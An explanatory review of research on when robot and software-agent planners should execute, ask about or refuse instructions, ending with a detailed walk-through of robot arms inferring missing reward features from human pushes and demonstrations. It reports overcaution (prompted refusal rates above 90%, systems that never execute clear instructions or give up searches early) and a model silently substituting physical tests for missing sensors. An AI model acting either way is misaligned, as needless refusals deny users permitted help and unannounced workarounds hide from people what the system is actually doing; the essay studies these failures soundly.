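Language models that plan for robots have often accepted requests they should not have. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) paired images from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some instructions were ambiguous, some mentioned objects that weren't there, and 1,067 required an ability the robot lacked. For example, a robot with only a camera and a gripper can't tell whether an orange smells bad. The best of the six models, Gemini 2.5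 Flash, held back on 39.0% of the instructions and accepted the other 61%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model designed for robots, held back on only 16.5%.

Yeke and colleagues also examined GPT-5.4's errors. In 188 cases, the model replaced a missing sensor with a physical test, such as squeezing an object to judge a property it could not sense. This is silent approximation at the planning stage. More reasoning made the problem worse, perhaps because it gave the model more chances to invent workarounds.

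Telling the models that they could decline made them do so far more often. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, the robotics model's refusal rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8%, and adding examples raised it to 93.6%. However, the model should decline every instruction in the benchmark, so one that refused everything would score 100%. The change may also have increased false refusals.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, treats the two mistakes as costs to balance. The system estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and then executes it, asks a question or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected cost:

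| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is clear with probability $p$ and otherwise infeasible. The expected loss is $3(1-p)$ for executing it, 1 for asking, and $4p$ for refusing. The system should therefore execute if $p$ is above 2/3, refuse if $p$ is below 1/4, and ask in between.

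The difficulty is estimating the probabilities. One version of the system has a language model classify the instruction ten times and counts the votes. Ten identical votes don't prove that the model is right, so the system adds a small number of imaginary votes, $\nu$, to each of the four categories. After ten votes for "clear", the expected cost of executing is

$$\frac{(5 + 3 + 20)\,\nu}{10 + 4\nu}$$

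and the expected cost of asking is exactly 1. The system executes the instruction only if $\nu$ is below 5/12, or about 0.42. For two of the six model set-ups, the value fitted to the data was higher than that. Those versions never executed a clear instruction, even when the vote was unanimous.

The full system avoids this failure by adding the model's own ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions in any of the six set-ups. However, it executed 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% when the same models were asked a single direct question. If 95 out of 100 requests in a home are clear, the full system would respond to about 27 of them with an unnecessary question or refusal.

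The trade was worthwhile under Derner's costs, as the average cost per household instruction fell from 0.83 to 0.28. The direct question led to only one unsafe execution across all the set-ups, so most of the reduction must have come from avoiding other mistakes, probably including acting on ambiguous or infeasible instructions. A household that minds interruptions more could choose different costs and reach a different conclusion. The tests covered only decisions about text, not the movements that would follow.

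Adding a refusal can be harder when a robot has no separate planner. A vision-language-action policy is a single network that turns images and words directly into movements. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six versions of these policies in simulation with empty, meaningless and infeasible instructions. In two of them, the instruction determined which task the robot did but not whether it started moving. Putting "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction stopped none of the six.

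A more successful remedy was to compare the policy's first movements with those it produced for an empty instruction, and to hold the robot still if the two were nearly the same. This worked on inputs without a task in five of the six versions. Infeasible instructions may be harder to catch this way, because they can contain familiar words that change the robot's movements. Fine-tuning a policy to stay still on inputs without a task did not stop it from starting on infeasible instructions.

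Sometimes a robot has to act before it can know whether to refuse a request. A robot looking for a plate in a kitchen can't conclude there is none until it has searched. *VLN-NF* (2026) shows that simply adding a "not found" action to a navigation system can make it give up too early, which is a false refusal if the object is there.

Software agents face a similar problem with much larger collections. Their skills are often written procedures or code, and an agent has to find the right one before it starts work. *SkillBrowser* (2026) describes a search tool for 26,262 candidate skills that returns nothing if every candidate breaks a required constraint, if every candidate lacks a required ability, or if none scores above a minimum. This is better than always returning the closest match, but the tool has to identify which requirements are strict. It could still accept an unsuitable skill if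 the user only implies a preference or a skill description omits a limitation.

Closely related skills are especially hard to tell apart. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) pairs each suitable skill with a similar one that conflicts with the request. On 118 requests where the skills differed in a field or parameter, specialised search tools put a suitable skill in the top three results 86% to 95% of the time. The top three included a suitable skill and excluded the conflicting one only 2% to 7% of the time. On another set of 309 requests, the suitable skill ranked above its conflicting partner in only 52% to 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A high similarity score is therefore poor evidence that a skill meets the exact request.

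### Finding gaps before users do

An organisation with written rules can compare them with its agent's skills to look for gaps in advance, rather than waiting for the agent to refuse a request. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that checks financial documents in mortgage applications. A language model turns the company's rules into written skills, each linked to the rule it came from. The model then looks for rules whose expected behaviour no skill covers and drafts a test case for each.

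A test case has an expected result, so it can reveal a skill that has the right name but gives the wrong answer. The system also creates cases from changes to the rules, records of the agent's work, and corrections by human reviewers. The corrections are important because they can reveal needs that nobody wrote down, which a list of uncovered rules would miss.

Revising a skill to fill one gap can open another. If the revision fixes 15 routine cases and breaks 10 unusual ones, the overall score improves even though the agent handles the unusual cases worse. Shu and colleagues therefore require the success rate in every category to stay close to or above its starting level. They also retest a sample of problems that earlier revisions solved. These checks protect known kinds of request, but as with the cells in a grid of gaits, a loss that no category distinguishes can still go unnoticed.

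Some software agents can write a missing skill when they need it. *Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents* (Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests such a system in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and music players. The system retrieves existing code, writes whatever else the task needs, and runs the result. If the program passes the tests, the system extracts reusable parts and adds them to the library. It also merges similar parts, so separate functions for logging in to a phone and a payment app can become one function for logging in to any app.

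Starting from an empty library, the system built 159 reusable parts from 30 training scenarios. It then completed 98.2% of the standard test tasks and 97.8% of a harder set that included new apps. On the harder set, it scored 15.8 percentage points higher than a version that didn't build on earlier solutions. So a system that can extend its library doesn't have to refuse or silently approximate a request that its current library can't express.

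This works well in AppWorld because the simulator can run a new program safely and check the result, for instance whether a payment reached the right person. A household robot can check that the bowl is in the microwave, but it usually has no test for whether it moved the way the user wanted. It needs feedback from the user, who may find it easier to push the arm onto a better path than to explain what was wrong.

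## A robot arm that estimates whether it can explain a person's corrections

When someone pushes a robot arm onto a better path, the arm can interpret the push only in terms of the features it knows. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes an arm away from her body. The arm has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the height of the cup it is carrying, so the arm learns to move closer to the table. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues have the arm estimate both which weighting of its features best explains the push and how well any weighting can explain it.

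*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. Both papers use an arm with seven joints and no stored policies. A planner computes a new path for each weighting of the features, so the arm may be unable to represent the intended behaviour because a feature is missing, but not because it has too few policies.

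### How the estimate works

The arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. It knows three features, all of them costs: fast movement, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the feature totals along a path $x$, and $w$ the weights that a person gives them. The system assumes that the person chooses the path with probability

$$P(x \mid w, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(x')}}$$

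where the sum covers the paths the person could have chosen, represented by a sample of 1,500. If $\beta$ is zero, every path is equally likely. If it is very large, the person almost always chooses the cheapest one. Earlier methods usually fixed $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights and call it situational confidence.

The system keeps a belief $b(w,\beta)$, a probability for each combination of weights and $\beta$, and updates it after each demonstration:

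$$b'(w,\beta) \propto P(x \mid w,\beta)\, b(w,\beta)$$

The weight vector must have length 1, because otherwise doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ would give the same probabilities, and the size of $\beta$ would not be meaningful. For demonstrations, the system considers 19 weightings and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100.

Suppose one weighting counts only speed, and under it a person picks a path with a cost of 4 over a path with a cost of 1 on three occasions. With $\beta = 1$, each pick has a probability of $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-1})$, or about 0.047, and all three together have a probability of about 0.0001. With $\beta = 0$, all three together have a probability of $0.5^3 = 0.125$. If the two values of $\beta$ were equally likely at the start, $\beta = 0$ now has a probability of 99.9%.

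That could simply mean speed is the wrong thing to count. Suppose a second weighting counts only closeness to the laptop and gives the chosen path a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 4. With $\beta = 1$, this weighting gives the three picks a probability of 0.86. If all four combinations of weighting and $\beta$ were equally likely at the start, this one now has a probability of about 78%. The picks are evidence of a missing feature only when the estimate of $\beta$ is low under every weighting.

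The system can then stop and ask the person what they meant. To do this, it needs only the person's behaviour, whereas computing a reward residual requires scored states. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot could ignore input it cannot explain and carry on. This keeps the robot from learning something false from the input, but the person may think their push had an effect unless the robot tells them otherwise.

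### Twelve demonstrations in four situations

To test the method, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide the arm by hand from the shelf to the table. When they were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, a known feature, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the correct weighting. The best value of $\beta$ was 100, the highest available, for one good demonstration, but about 1 for all 12 combined, because two people had come too close to the laptop.

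The participants also had to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the arm had no feature for. The system then correctly spread its belief almost evenly over the weightings and put most of it on the lowest values of $\beta$.

Keeping the cup close to the table was harder to interpret, although the arm's model included that feature. The model penalised the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best path dropped straight down and then ran along the tabletop. Because most people lowered the cup gradually, a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt, and no weighting stood out clearly. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the system identified the correct weighting with reasonably high confidence.

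In the remaining test, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position. Some of their paths also avoided the laptop, and for these the system was highly confident that the laptop was what mattered.

### Learning from a push

The arm has to respond to a push while it is moving, which leaves no time to update the full belief. Instead, the system works out how the push $u$ would bend the rest of the path and change the known features. It then finds $u^*$, the weakest push that would have produced the same feature values, and estimates

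$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of a push and $\lambda$ is the weight on the person's effort. The idea is that people don't waste effort. Suppose someone pushes mostly sideways with a strength of 5, and a downward push with a strength of 1 would have lowered the cup just as much. The difference in brackets is $25 - 1 = 24$. If the weakest equivalent push had a strength of 4.9, the difference would be about 1 and the estimate about 24 times as high. The sideways push was probably about something other than height.

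The system turns $\hat\beta$ into a factor $p$ between 0 and 1, which is higher when a known feature is likely to explain the push. It then changes the weights by

$$w' = w - \alpha\, p\, \left(\Phi(x_{\text{pushed}}) - \Phi(x_{\text{planned}})\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A standard method, which takes every push at face value, has $p = 1$.

To calibrate $p$, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 more people, who corrected the cup's height, its angle or its distance from their bodies. They then calculated what $\hat\beta$ would have been if the arm's model had included only some of these features. It was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the included ones, so a system with $p = 1$ would have learned from them anyway.

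A user study with 12 participants compared the new method with the standard one. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the arm's model left out the feature that people had to correct. Everyone used both methods in random order, without knowing how they worked. Participants saw the desired path for each task, and the researchers measured regret as the difference in features between that path and the one the arm took.

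When the feature was missing, the new method had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the arm had the feature, neither measure differed significantly, though a study of 12 people can't rule out a small disadvantage. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't rate it significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because an arm without a feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright, even if it avoids learning the wrong thing from a push.

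All of this depends on a person being there to push the arm. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, notes that continuous human monitoring is costly and that some methods therefore let the robot decide when to ask for help. One of them, AIM, learns to predict when a person would step in, and its developers have tested it in simulated driving and grid worlds. Such a predictor probably works best in situations like those where people have stepped in before.

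### When a known feature stands in for the missing one

The result for the demonstrations that happened to avoid the laptop is the most worrying, because high confidence would not prompt the arm to query the person. Suppose the person who made the three picks in the earlier example wanted to keep the cup away from her body. The laptop is next to her, so the path that avoids her also avoids the laptop. The system assigns 78% probability to the laptop weighting with $\beta = 1$, and further picks in the same layout raise that probability.

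Now suppose someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table. The path away from her body passes over it and costs 4 under the laptop weighting, while the path close to her costs 1. The arm takes the path close to her. If she keeps choosing the other one, the belief changes as follows:

| Picks so far | Laptop weighting, $\beta = 1$ | Either weighting, $\beta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in the first layout | 78% | 22% |
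| 10 in the first layout | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 in the first layout, 3 in the second | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Seven more picks in the old layout reinforce the mistake, while three in the new layout reveal it. In the real study, some participants ignored the laptop and took a short path around their bodies. The system had low confidence in every weighting for these demonstrations. When it combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed low, with a slight preference for the laptop.

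Bobu and colleagues point out that an arm that relies on a stand-in feature can still do its original task well. This holds only while the two features coincide. The same problem arises with the passenger who doesn't want to brace. On ordinary trips, gentle driving also saves energy, so a car that learned from her choices could infer with high confidence that she cares about saving energy. The error would show only when the two goals conflicted, such as when a van pulled out.

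### What low and high confidence can't distinguish

A stand-in is easier to find when the model has many features. If weights can be positive or negative, and a person chooses between two paths that differ in any known feature, some weighting ranks the chosen path higher. With $d$ features, barring coincidences, some weighting can explain any $d$ choices together. A model with 50 features could explain 50 choices made by tossing a coin, and would have an even chance of explaining 100. The arm had only three features and no negative weights, which made a missing feature much easier to detect.

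Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem for expressive models and perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. A single demonstration is not enough to detect a missing feature in such a model, so the system needs a lot of varied input, and the table shows that variety matters more than quantity.

Low confidence can also result from a wrong assumption about how people choose, and the method can't distinguish this from a missing feature. A person who is careless, or who struggles to move a heavy arm, may choose inefficient paths even though the arm's model includes every feature they care about. The gradual lowering of the cup was a mild example, and more demonstrations resolved it. A robot that asked for a new feature after every clumsy push would soon annoy its user.

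### Teaching a new feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced a way for users to teach the arm a missing feature by hand, and *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) developed it further. When $\beta$ falls below a threshold, the arm asks for feature traces. To teach distance from a laptop, the person holds the arm directly above the laptop and moves it steadily outwards, then repeats this in other directions. The feature's value should be highest at the start of each trace and decrease along it.

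The person never has to give a number, because the order of the states is enough. A neural network $\phi$ learns to predict which of two states came earlier in a trace:

$$P\left(\phi(s) > \phi(s')\right) = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

A trace with 31 states, about the average in the experiments, contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces contain 4,650. The training also moves all the starting points towards one value and all the end points towards another. The arm then adds the feature with a weight of zero and uses the original push to adjust that weight. Because the arm plans each path from scratch, it can use the feature immediately, whereas a library of stored policies would first need new successor features.

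An expert could teach simple features, such as height above the table, with about four traces, but complex ones, such as avoiding the space between two objects, took many more. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were less accurate than the expert's on average but far better than untrained ones.

In three tasks with one feature missing, the arm used the novices' features to learn a reward closer to the true one than a neural network learned from demonstrations, even though the network had expert demonstrations on the real arm. This advantage was no longer reliable when the novices' features had to make up the whole reward.

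The researchers told participants which feature to teach, but someone who has just pushed an arm away may know only that its movement felt wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people might not know how to teach an abstract feature such as comfort, and that teaching strict constraints would be cumbersome. Like the humanoid's rewards, these features depend on a single state, so traces couldn't teach a rhythm either.

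### Asking about neglected features

Recent work has concentrated on an easier problem, in which the system knows the feature but people have taught it badly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, replace the single $\beta$ with one for each feature. With rewards in place of costs, the probability of a demonstration becomes

$$P(x) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(x)\right)$$

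The demonstrations look the same whether the person paid no attention to feature $i$ while demonstrating ($\beta_i$ close to zero) or doesn't care about it ($w_i$ close to zero). They depend only on the product $\beta_i w_i$, so the robot has to ask the person which is the case.

The robot decides what to ask about by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People trying to keep a cup upright hold it at nearly the same angle every time, but the cup's distance from the laptop may vary widely if they aren't thinking about that distance. The robot names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations. It then uses the new demonstrations mainly for that feature and the original ones for the rest.

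Twelve people tried this with a real arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they either received no guidance, watched the robot carry out its current plan, or were told which feature it was uncertain about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale where the test paths span a range of 1. The learned reward worsened by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. People who had watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had got wrong.

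The gain came largely from how the system used the new demonstrations. When it relied on them for the neglected feature in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Five participants preferred hearing the feature named, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

### Showing two behaviours before acting

Choosing between two paths takes less effort than demonstrating a new one. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the same diagnosis to decide which paths to show. The system keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards its earlier estimates for neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then looks for the pair of paths whose comparison should reveal the most about the weights. If the weight on distance from a person is uncertain, the two paths will usually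 differ in that distance.

In simulation, this recovered 13.0% more reward than a standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. In a study with 12 people, the targeted questions and a hint that named the uncertain feature each improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. But the researchers gave the system the correct diagnosis in both these user studies, so the results don't show how well people would do if the robot asked about the wrong feature.

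The hint directs people to concentrate on one feature, so their answers reveal little about how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the results with hints peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without help.

Merker and colleagues showed the paths in simulation because running arbitrary ones on a real arm would be unsafe. A safety filter would remove the worst paths, but people need to see bad behaviour to reject it. The same approach would let a robot check its interpretation before it acts. The system could show the person with the laptop beside her a simulation with the laptop on the other side of the table and the path the arm would take. She would see the cup pass close to her body and could object before the arm moved.

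Both 2026 methods start from a fixed list of candidate features, so neither is designed to find a missing one. A language model can propose or filter that list, and it might well include abrupt braking if someone described the passenger's request. But the way the system chooses questions steers it away from features that aren't on the list. If two paths match on every listed feature, the system predicts an even chance of either answer, whatever the weights are. The answer can't change the weights, so the system would never ask the person to compare those paths.

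Such a pair would expose a missing feature. Suppose the laptop is in the middle of the table and two mirror-image paths pass it at the same distance, height and speed, one on the person's side and one on the far side. If she consistently prefers the far side, no weighting of the known features can explain it, however many there are. The robot could then ask her for feature traces. A few such comparisons would add little work, but the designer would still have to guess which differences are worth showing.
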